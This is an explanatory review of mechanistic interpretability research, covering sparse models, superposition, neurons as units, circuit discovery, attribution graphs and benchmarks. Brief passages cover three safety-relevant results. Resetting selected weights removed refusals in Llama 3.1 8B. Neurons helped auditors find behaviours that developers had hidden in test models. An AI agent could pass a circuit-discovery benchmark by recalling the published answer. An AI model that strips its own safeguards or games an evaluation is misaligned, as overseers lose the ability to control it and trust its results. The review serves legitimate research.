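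Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Gao and colleagues were able to make the circuits smaller and the model more capable by widening the model without adding nonzero weights. But they struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey, describes the same limit.

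In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained models with about 416 million weights, of which they set between 25% and 90% to zero. Even the sparsest model had about 42 million nonzero weights, but the models learned only a narrow set of artificial logic proofs.

Their results also bear on whether understanding each circuit separately is enough to understand how they work together. Some proofs needed one rule, such as proving "p and q", while others combined rules, such as proving "(p and q) or r". The circuits for combined proofs included components missing from the circuits for the corresponding single rules. Without these components, a sparse model was worse at the combined proofs but kept most of its accuracy on the single rules. A researcher who understood the circuit for every rule would still not know how the model combined them.

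Much of a sparse model also remains unexplained. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, had a language model describe where the predictions changed, and checked each description on new text. The descriptions passed this check for 15% of the nonzero weights in one of Gao and colleagues' models and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed.

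A small, readable circuit can also be wrong. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, largely reproduced the finding that sparse models have smaller circuits, then ran the same kind of search on a nonsense task: predicting "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, where a sensible model would predict "he" or "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 parts that did this with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible task took about ten parts, so circuit size carries some information. Drori attributes the result to the search method and does not treat it as evidence against sparse training.

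Another approach, which may need fewer resources, is to limit how many neurons are active at once. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer to be active for any token. They had a language model describe what each of 100 neurons responded to, then use the description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new text. The guesses were correct 87% of the time, compared with 61% for a dense model that predicted text equally well and 50% for chance. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to eight required only about 2.3 times as many neurons in total to keep the model's performance the same, but nobody knows whether the increase would stay this modest in a large model.

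### What sparse models reveal about ordinary ones

Biologists can't retrain an existing organism to have simpler wiring. They can evolve bacteria in the laboratory or build simple gene circuits from scratch, but that produces a different organism and leaves the original no easier to understand. Likewise, training a sparse language model doesn't make an existing dense one easier to understand. Replacing the dense model would also be impractical if, as Gao and colleagues think, sparse models are unlikely ever to match the efficiency of dense ones. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls the need to train a new model a downside of the method, which the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

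Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. In one test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark from double to single and sent the change across a bridge. The dense model became much more likely to close the text with a single mark. In a second test, they tried to make the dense model end a line of code with a colon, but the effect was weaker. Both tests used small models and parts that the researchers picked by hand.

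Bridges require a readable copy to match the original model's activations as well as its outputs, which reduces the risk that the copy gives the right answers by a different method. The two models could still compute those activations differently between bridges.

Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model on one important behaviour, such as deception, which would take less work than explaining everything a large model does. They also hope to build sparse models as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, and use their circuits as a guide to what to look for in larger dense models. That would work only if sparse and dense models solve problems in similar ways. The mistake they share on long nested lists is encouraging, but it is only one example.

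## What the parts of a trained network are

Genes and proteins are physical objects that a chemist can isolate, so systems biologists never had to decide what a gene regulatory network is made of. Their argument over modules was about how to group those parts. A trained network also has obvious parts, its neurons and weights, but for years many interpretability researchers doubted that neurons were the right units for an explanation. The choice of units matters because even a simple method can look tangled when described in the wrong ones.

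### Neurons that respond to unrelated inputs

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. The best-known example, in InceptionV1, responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) recalls two 2023 attempts to measure this. In a small model at Anthropic, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, which meant the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. A project at OpenAI found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

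The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has only two numbers for representing three features, A, B and C. It can point them in three directions, 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later neuron can read a feature by using the feature's two numbers as its weights. If only A is present, the layer holds (1, 0). The totals are 1 for A and −0.5 each for B and C. Negative totals become zero, so the later neurons read A correctly and read B and C as absent. If A and B are both present, the layer holds (0.5, 0.87), and each of them reads as 0.5, half its true strength. If all three are present, they cancel out and the layer holds (0, 0), the same as when no feature is present.

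Superposition therefore works well only when features rarely occur together. Small networks trained on artificial data learn arrangements like this when the features are rare. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for a huge number of directions that barely overlap, so it could store many more features with less interference.

The first number in the example changes with all three features, so a researcher who studied it alone would call it polysemantic. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Two features with the directions (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) also each affect both numbers, because they aren't aligned with the neurons, but they fit into two dimensions without interfering.

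### Extracting features with a sparse autoencoder

If a layer's features are in superposition, researchers need a way to separate them. The most popular tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train on the activations of the first. It works in three steps:

1. It takes a layer's activations, h, and computes a much longer list of feature activations, f = max(0, Wh + b).
2. It gives each feature a fixed direction and adds these directions together in the proportions f, which produces a copy of the original activations, ĥ.
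3. Training adjusts the weights and directions to make the copy accurate while using few features, by minimizing

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the error in the copy, and the second is a penalty on active features. The researcher chooses λ, which sets the balance between the two. If the directions have length 1 and are at right angles, a feature with a true strength of a adds (a − f)² + λf to the total. This amount is smallest when f = a − λ/2, or when f = 0 if a − λ/2 is negative. With λ = 0.4, the autoencoder records a feature of strength 1 as 0.8 and misses a feature of strength 0.2. A lower λ would preserve the weak feature, but more features would then be active at once, which makes the result harder to read. Some newer designs limit the number of active features directly, which avoids the shrinkage but still leaves weak features out.

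The researcher also chooses how many features the autoencoder can have, and more features give a finer description. A small autoencoder might have one feature for European cities, while a larger one has separate features for Paris and Rome. Two autoencoders of the same size can also find different features if their training starts from different random weights. The list of features therefore depends partly on the tool, and there may be no correct number of them.

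The copies also lose information. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* (2024) estimated that replacing one layer's activations with a leading autoencoder's copy usually made a language model predict text as badly as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Converting errors into computing power is difficult, but studying circuits would require inserting autoencoders at several layers, which could lose more information.

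In 2025, sparse autoencoders also performed worse than simpler methods on practical tasks. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that a linear classifier trained directly on a model's activations recognised harmful requests better than classifiers restricted to a few autoencoder features. The comparison favours the direct classifier, which can use any direction that helps with the task, whereas the autoencoder was not trained for the task. Still, if the autoencoder had found the units the model uses, a few of them should have been enough to match the direct classifier. By December, the team had given up ambitious reverse-engineering for work on specific safety problems, as it explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

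*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) raises a more basic problem. Sparse autoencoders, like several other interpretability methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks whose weights are still random. Such networks have learned nothing, so a sensible-looking feature is weak evidence of what a trained network has learned unless it does better than features from a random one. The title refers to a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon.

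These results have not ended work on the method. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) for June included a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

### Dividing up the weights

A sparse autoencoder describes the activations in a layer but not how the network computed them. Some researchers therefore try to write the weights between two layers as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the input and adds one pattern to the output.

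Suppose a layer takes in two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and puts out 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. In the data, x₁ and x₂ are always either equal or opposite. Two pieces reproduce the layer exactly:

- The first adds 2(x₁ + x₂) to both outputs.
- The second adds x₁ − x₂ to the first output and subtracts it from the second.

Only the first piece contributes when the two inputs are equal, and only the second when they are opposite. Each such pair of inputs therefore needs just one piece, which isn't apparent from the four original weights. A researcher could instead use one piece for each output, but then every pair would need both. Because a set of weights can be divided in endless ways, researchers usually look for pieces that add up to the original weights and use as few of them as possible for each input. The researcher imposes this preference for few pieces, as with an autoencoder.

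Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, applied a recent version called VPD to a language model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, notes that VPD found fewer active pieces than there were neurons. If neurons routinely combined several unrelated mechanisms, we would expect more pieces than neurons. This is evidence against superposition in the neurons, although VPD may have missed some pieces.

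Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the list of numbers that a language model keeps for each token. Every layer reads from this list and adds to it, so dozens of layers share its limited space. She expects less superposition among neurons because there is less need to save space there, and because superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If she is right, researchers could study neurons directly even though the information passing between them is compressed.

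### A new look at the old evidence

*Zoom In*, which Cammarata co-wrote, gave the field its standard example of superposition, in which InceptionV1 spreads a car feature over dog neurons. He and his colleagues had assumed that later neurons recovered the feature from those dog neurons. In October 2026 Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued that this was a misreading, reporting that no later neuron reads that combination. He knows of no other published circuit with the same structure. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he also now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape common to both.

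He also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. In the last layer of the new version, 99% to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This shows that the confusion in those layers was avoidable. It is weaker evidence about what caused the confusion in the original, because the architecture changed.

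A better test is to make the network smaller. If superposition were responsible, having fewer neurons should force more unrelated features to share a neuron. Cammarata trained versions of the improved network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones covered broader categories instead. For example, one neuron covered many kinds of car. But these were image classifiers, and a language model has far more to represent.

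In language models, he attributes most apparent polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. A neuron that first detected the letters "iy" grew during training to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think its inputs were unrelated.

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, since neurons in recent language models can have negative as well as positive activations. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2% to 4%. He calls the audit preliminary and says the figures change with the threshold for counting weak activations and with what counts as one job. Because the figures count poles rather than neurons, a neuron with one job when positive and a different job when negative would not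 lower the 90%.

The replies were mixed. According to *Media Monitor*, Potts thought the essay was little more than a hunch and didn't make the underlying problems any easier, although he had earlier argued that trained networks should be easier to understand than biological systems. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of the best models' internals. His estimate describes what people have explained so far, so it doesn't contradict the claim that most neurons could be explained.

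### Putting neuron descriptions to the test

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, that describing a model's computation took no more neurons than autoencoder features, the main alternative to neurons. In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, which reports measurements to accompany Cammarata's essay.

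Researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many groups of neurons, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and one shared expert always runs. At each layer, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. A loss of 2, for example, would rise to 2.058, and the model would typically give the correct token about 6% less probability.

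The test removes all the weak activations together, so it can detect many small effects that add up, as they do in the omnigenic model of disease. But an average over ordinary text can hide serious damage to a rare ability. The set of weak activations also changes with every token, so the result doesn't mean that 92% of the neurons are useless.

Tigges and colleagues then grouped each neuron's strong activations by which other neurons caused them and which used them. Most neurons had either a single group (a "mode") or one that mattered far more than the rest. Tigges and colleagues concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* reports that even neurons strongly associated with one concept consistently respond to others, though each concept tends to produce its own range of activation. Both findings could be right if the other concepts mostly produce weaker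 activations, which Tigges and colleagues found to matter less.

For the last test, AI agents wrote a description of each neuron. Another model used the description to judge whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was 95% accurate when the alternative was random text. Random text is easy to reject, so a description that just said "places in America" might pass this test for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. Accuracy could also be misleading if strong activations are rare. Suppose a neuron fires in one passage out of 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time in both directions. Among 100,000 passages, the judge would correctly identify 95 of the 100 in which the neuron fires, along with 4,995 false alarms.

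Tigges and colleagues also tested whether a description could replace its neuron. They ablated the neuron, which made the model's predictions worse, then used the description to simulate the missing strong activations token by token. The simulation recovered 73% of the damage that could be restored. This is better evidence than the 95% because a vague description would be little use for simulating a neuron. But the test replaces one neuron at a time, and errors might accumulate if descriptions replaced thousands at once.

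### What a neuron adds to the output

Researchers have usually judged a neuron by the inputs that activate it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks instead at what the neuron contributes. A neuron always adds the same list of numbers to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one neuron is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The two topics seem unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" in both cases.

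In about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. This is a share of cases, not of neurons, so it would not include a neuron that contributed one concept in some contexts and an unrelated one in others. The neuron for "John" also shows that a useful description of a neuron's output may give little idea of when it will fire.

Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. Sharing neurons among facts helps explain how a model could store more facts than it has neurons, since 100 neurons can form 161,700 combinations of three. It also means that removing a neuron to erase one fact could damage others.

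Neurons have had mixed results in practical work. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons were about as good as trained methods for steering a model's behaviour. They also helped an auditor find behaviours that developers had hidden in test models. Neurons therefore share some of the sparse autoencoder's weakness at detection, but they need no extra training.

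### Larger models use more neurons

The 92.2% figure came from one model and left its shared expert untouched. inneratom-ai (2026) calculated in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons once the shared expert is included. If all the active neurons compete on equal terms, the model needs 12% of them to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. The correction is fair, but 12% is still sparse.

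inneratom-ai then applied the same limit to 23 open models. In each of the four families of dense models, which have no separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew so much faster that the number needed rose in every family:

| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
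|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

A person who spent ten seconds on each of those 286,000 neurons would need 33 days to get through a single token. Even if each neuron is easy to understand, people will need software to examine most of them, or a way to pick out the few neurons responsible for the behaviour they want to explain.

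inneratom-ai also questioned why expert neurons look so specialised. If a router sends an expert mostly computer code, any neuron in that expert will seem to specialise in code. In two mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering program made the neurons look almost as selective as sorting them with the router did. Nobody has yet run this check on the model that Tigges and colleagues used, whose router depends much less on which token it receives.

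### The parallel with biological modules

Some of this dispute comes from using different definitions, as the dispute over biological modules did. The neuron for "John" looks polysemantic to a researcher who asks what activates it, but not to one who asks what it contributes. Scale causes a similar problem, because similar idioms in two languages could count as one concept or two, just as the collagen and elastic fibres could count as one module or two. Cammarata thinks it matters little where that line falls, but it does matter why the inputs share a neuron. If they share it because they have a common meaning or output, the neuron is a reasonable unit even if its function takes several words to describe.

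A part with several functions can still be a useful unit of analysis. *Krüppel* belongs to all three dynamical modules in the fly embryo, but biologists can describe what it does in each region, so they have no reason to stop treating it as a gene. The modes that Tigges and colleagues describe would make neurons intelligible in the same way, provided each neuron has only a few. One of their examples is a neuron for Colorado with a rare mode for tornadoes, which they could easily have missed with a smaller sample of text.

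If unfamiliar text kept revealing new modes, the descriptions would fail where a safety researcher most needs them. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing neurons on gibberish, patterns that a model must learn from the prompt itself, and prompts designed to defeat its safeguards. Researchers could write the descriptions from ordinary text, then use them unchanged to predict the neurons' activations on these inputs. They would also have to learn more about the model's behaviour from the predictions than from reading the prompt.

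## How circuits in trained networks are found and tested

An attention head or neuron can be easy to describe but have no effect on the behaviour a researcher wants to explain. To find the parts that do affect it, researchers often use activation patching, which replaces a part's activation with the value it had on a different input. This resembles a gene knockdown but is more precise, because patching can swap one piece of information for another.

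### Patching a pair of sentences

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early circuit in a language model. The paper examines how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, predicts the next word after openings such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The correct word is "Mary", the indirect object.

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and a token's probability is proportional to e raised to its score. Wang and colleagues measured how far the score for "Mary" exceeded the score for "John". The difference averaged 3.56 over many such sentences, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one (e^3.56 ≈ 35).

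Activation patching then takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and record the score difference.
2. Run it on a sentence with the same structure but three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Paul gave a drink to", and save the output of every attention head.
3. Run the original sentence again, but replace one head's output with its saved value.
4. Record how much the score difference changes. If it falls from 3.5 to 2, the head was carrying information that helped the model choose "Mary".

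The researcher repeats this for every head and many pairs of sentences. Both sentences in a pair need a name at the end, but only the first repeats a name, so a large drop suggests that the head helps determine which name the model gives.

A head can affect the answer directly or by changing later heads. Gene knockouts also leave direct and indirect effects hard to separate, which made it hard for the DREAM teams to tell cascades from feed-forward loops. Wang and colleagues separated the two for heads with a variant called path patching, which passes the replaced value along chosen routes only, so they could measure a head's effect on the output while every other head kept its original value.

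Wang and colleagues started at the output and worked backwards. Three heads in late layers directly raised the score of "Mary", the right answer. These heads attended mostly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whatever name they attended to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the head's top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Four earlier heads steered the copying heads away from "John", using information from heads that detect repeated names. Two other heads lowered the score of "Mary".

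The finished circuit had 26 heads in seven groups. Together they find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. If this is right, repeating "Mary" as well should lead the model to make more mistakes. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name higher 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra mention of "John" caused no such increase. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found this weakness without knowing the circuit.

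### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also proposed three tests for a circuit:

- **Faithfulness.** The circuit, run alone with the other parts ablated, should perform like the full model. Theirs had a score difference of about 3.1, or 87% of the model's 3.56.
- **Completeness.** The circuit should contain every part the model uses for the task. To check this, a researcher removes the same parts from the circuit and from the full model, and sees whether the two still perform alike.
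- **Minimality.** The circuit should contain nothing unnecessary. For each part, there should be some set of other parts whose removal makes this one matter.

A circuit can be faithful without being complete. Suppose a model has two identical circuits, either of which can do the task, and a researcher proposes only one of them. That circuit is perfectly faithful. But if the researcher removes its parts from both the proposed circuit and the full model, the proposed circuit has nothing left while the model still works, so the proposed circuit is incomplete. A test of minimality has to allow for removing other parts first, because otherwise both circuits would look unnecessary.

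The indirect-object circuit passed the completeness test when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. It failed when they searched for the set whose removal made the circuit and the model differ most. That difference was as much as 3.09, almost the size of the original score difference. Every head passed the minimality test, though some contributed as little as 1%. A much smaller circuit without the backup heads, which take over when others are removed, was about as faithful but easier to prove incomplete.

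The 87% also depends on parts of the model that nobody explained. Wang and colleagues ablated only attention heads and left all its neurons running. When they removed every layer of neurons after the first, the model could no longer do the task.

### What to put in place of a missing part

A faithfulness score also depends on how the researcher ablates the parts of the network outside the circuit. Zero ablation sets each part's activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a set of inputs, and counterfactual ablation sets it to its value on a paired input, as activation patching does.

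Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, define faithfulness as a ratio:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

Suppose the full model's score difference is 5. The circuit supplies 3 of this, and a head outside the circuit supplies the other 2 whatever the names are. With zero ablation, the circuit alone scores 3 and the empty model scores 0, so faithfulness is (3 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.6. With mean ablation, the outside head keeps supplying its average of 2. If the circuit's contribution averages zero, the circuit now scores 5 and the empty model scores 2, so faithfulness is (5 − 2)/(5 − 2) = 1. The same circuit gets a different score under each method, and the lower score is the right one if the researcher also wants to explain the constant 2.

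Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. They took the mean over sentences with three different names, because one name appears twice in every original sentence and averaging over those would have kept that information.

The choice of ablation also affects which circuit a search finds. Mueller and colleagues measured the average gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1 over a range of circuit sizes. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2, circuits found by one search method had a gap of 0.29 when the search used mean ablation and 0.03 when it used counterfactual ablation, while random circuits had a gap of 0.75. In the much larger Llama 3.1 8B, the method's two gaps were only 0.04 and 0.01. The scoring used counterfactual ablation, which favours circuits found the same way.

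### Attribution graphs

Wang and colleagues needed many sentences of the same form, and their parts were whole attention heads. Anthropic's attribution graphs trace how a model responds to a single prompt, using much smaller parts. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build a graph in five stages:

1. **Train a replacement.** They train a network called a cross-layer transcoder to reproduce the output of the model's neurons using features that are mostly inactive. Each feature reads from one layer and can write to all the later ones. Putting these features in place of the neurons gives a "replacement model".
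2. **Correct it for one prompt.** They add error terms to make up the difference between the features' output and the neurons' output. They also fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original model.
3. **Draw the edges.** The strength of an edge is the first feature's activation times the weight connecting it to the second. If a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a "Texas" feature, the edge contributes 3.
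4. **Prune.** They keep the parts with the most influence on the answer, which typically cuts the number of parts by a factor of ten and the behaviour explained by about 20%.
5. **Group and label.** A person groups features that play similar roles and names the groups.

Without the corrections, the largest replacement for an 18-layer model agreed with the original's most likely next token on only about half of the test prompts. With them, the two match exactly on the chosen prompt. But *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, points out that the match is exact only because the error terms supply whatever the features miss. It also describes a different study, in which the circuits the researchers actually interpreted had a faithfulness of 0.21.

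A graph describes the replacement model, so researchers have to test it by intervening on the original model. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues did this in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) with Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model released in 2024. For a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin", as well as a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used the intermediate step, because a memorised link from Dallas to Austin would not produce the capital of California.

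Ameisen and colleagues' graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit and another for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" changed the answer from 95 to 98, as though the model had added 9 to 9 for the last digit. By the same reasoning, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph separated the two paths correctly, but it couldn't be used to reliably predict the result of every intervention.

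Some of these tests were also easier to pass than they look, because Ameisen and colleagues usually changed several features at once and chose the layers where the intervention had the largest effect. Their more systematic checks gave mixed results. A feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating it in the original model. But when they made the same change to the replacement model and the original, the two diverged more with each layer.

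Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say that their published examples are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The graphs failed on a disguised request for malicious software, where nearly all the parts active on the disguised text were error terms. They also failed on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, tracing the answer "B" to the option labelled B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct, because that step depended on attention. Anthropic has since extended the graphs to explain attention patterns.

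### Circuit work in 2026

Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues describe how researchers from five organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, replicated and extended attribution graphs. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the method to a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. Each graph explains one feature at one position and one step, so it covers only a small part of how the model produces an image.

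Labelling by hand is slow, and even a pruned graph can have hundreds of parts and tens of thousands of edges. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) reports that language models can produce useful labels and groups, though the tests mainly used 15 reference graphs from one model. Automated labels would let researchers search many graphs for interesting ones, but would not make the graphs more faithful. Anthropic's researchers have also looked for ways to choose better interventions, and reported in May that a feature's connections to later parts predict whether changing the feature will steer the model.

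*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) presents a faster way to find the important parts of a network. Patching one part at a time is slow and misses combinations, so the method learns a ranking of all the parts together. Each training step picks a random number k, largely preserves the k highest-ranked parts, mostly replaces the rest with their values on a paired input, and then adjusts the ranking to improve the model's answer. Because k varies during training, a single ranking yields circuits of every size.

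Arora and colleagues also ranked the weights of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct by how much they mattered for refusal. The model had been trained to refuse some requests after it learned to predict text. Resetting the top 1% of weights to their values from before that later training removed refusals and left the model's abilities intact. This meets the standard of changing behaviour as intended, but a list of weights doesn't explain how the model determines which requests to refuse.

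### Tests where the answer is known

Interpretability researchers usually can't check a circuit against a correct answer. For *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording chose a system where this was possible. They simulated the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip with about 3,500 transistors, while it ran three video games. Engineers know exactly how this chip works, so the study was a real version of Lazebnik's thought experiment about a broken radio.

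Jonas and Kording then applied standard methods from neuroscience. They disabled one transistor at a time and found some whose loss stopped only one of the three games. Each of these transistors helps with some basic operation, such as adding two digits, that only one game happened to need, though a neuroscientist might have mistaken them for "Donkey Kong transistors". The activity of other transistors tracked the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, though they had no direct role in setting it. The methods revealed plenty of structure in the data, but nothing like an engineer's account of the chip.

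The data were complete and the wiring was known, so missing measurements can't explain the failure. That makes the study more worrying for interpretability than most of systems biology's failures. But a video game is a very broad behaviour, and a pair of sentences that differ only in their names isolates a much narrower one. Wang and colleagues also tested what their copying heads did, as well as whether removing them mattered.

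A planted circuit allows a more direct test. Mueller and colleagues trained a small model to do the indirect-object task with a circuit they had chosen in advance, then checked how well each search method ranked the circuit's edges above the others. The best method had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.44 for a random ranking. Patching every edge individually, which should measure each effect exactly, had only 0.28, so it usually ranked the true edges below the false ones. Yet the same method found the most faithful circuits for this task in GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest its results were uneven because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and because it ignores how edges act in combination.

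The best AUROC is about the same as the leading DREAM5 teams achieved on their simulated network. But the DREAM5 teams had to infer the wiring, whereas here the wiring was known and the task was to identify which connections one behaviour used. Full access to the network still did not make its circuit easy to find. One planted circuit is too little evidence to judge how well the methods work in general.

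### A shared benchmark

The rest of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses ordinary models with no known circuit. Its circuit track covers four kinds of task, including arithmetic and school science questions, in four models with up to 8 billion parameters. Researchers submit circuits or rankings, and the organisers score them on private test prompts.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest on MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One team averaged the scores from three existing methods, much as Marbach and colleagues had pooled the DREAM lists. On the main performance measure, where higher is better, the average beat all three methods on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 (2.11, against 1.85 for the best single method) and in a Qwen model. It did worse than two of the three on multiple-choice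 questions. No method won overall, and the best one depended on the measure.

The main measure is the area under a curve of faithfulness against circuit size. If circuits of every size performed exactly like the full model, the area would be 1. Arora and colleagues' method now leads with an average of 5.6, ahead of 1.95 for the second-placed entry. A score this high means that the circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the model does, which can happen when they leave out parts that work against it, like the two heads that lower the score of "Mary". Such a circuit contains parts that help with the task, but it doesn't describe how the model behaves. MIB's second measure, the gap between faithfulness and 1, tests how closely a circuit matches the model's behaviour.

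Arora and colleagues themselves criticise the main measure. It gives most of its weight to large circuits, so even a random ranking gets about 0.25 from circuits that contain between half and all of the model. If faithfulness rises steadily from 0 to 1 over that range, the area under the curve is ½ × ½ × 1 = 0.25. They propose an additional measure that counts how often a circuit scores the right answer above the wrong one and gives small circuits more weight.

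MIB and DREAM both score entries privately on a common set of tasks, but MIB is less blind. The DREAM5 organisers hid the gene names, whereas MIB entrants know the model and the task, and the indirect-object circuit has been public since 2022. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes this circuit from published accounts and identifies particular heads by number. An AI agent asked to discover the circuit could therefore score well by recalling it.

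Interpretability still lacks a set of test circuits nearly as large or varied as DREAM's set of simulated networks. A good test would use many planted circuits of different designs and sizes, with the answers hidden from entrants. It would also require entrants to say what each part does and to predict the results of new interventions, since a ranking of edges covers only the first of the four standards of success. Planted circuits might still be tidier than natural ones and so easier to recover, as DREAM's simulated networks were compared with yeast's.

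*Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models* suggests studying models trained on biological data, because experiments provide an external check. But the check is indirect, since such a model may not have learned the mechanisms that cells use.

### Many explanations for one network

Even when researchers have planted a known circuit in a network, other circuits in the same network may also pass every test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such circuits in a network small enough to search exhaustively. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1.

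They first listed every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly with the rest of the network deleted. They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a series of logical steps and found 45,543 readings consistent with the circuits' activations, an average of about 536 per circuit.

More than one interpretation of what a neuron computes can fit all of its activations. Suppose a neuron adds two inputs, each 0 or 1, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0 as "on", and AND if only 2 counts as "on".

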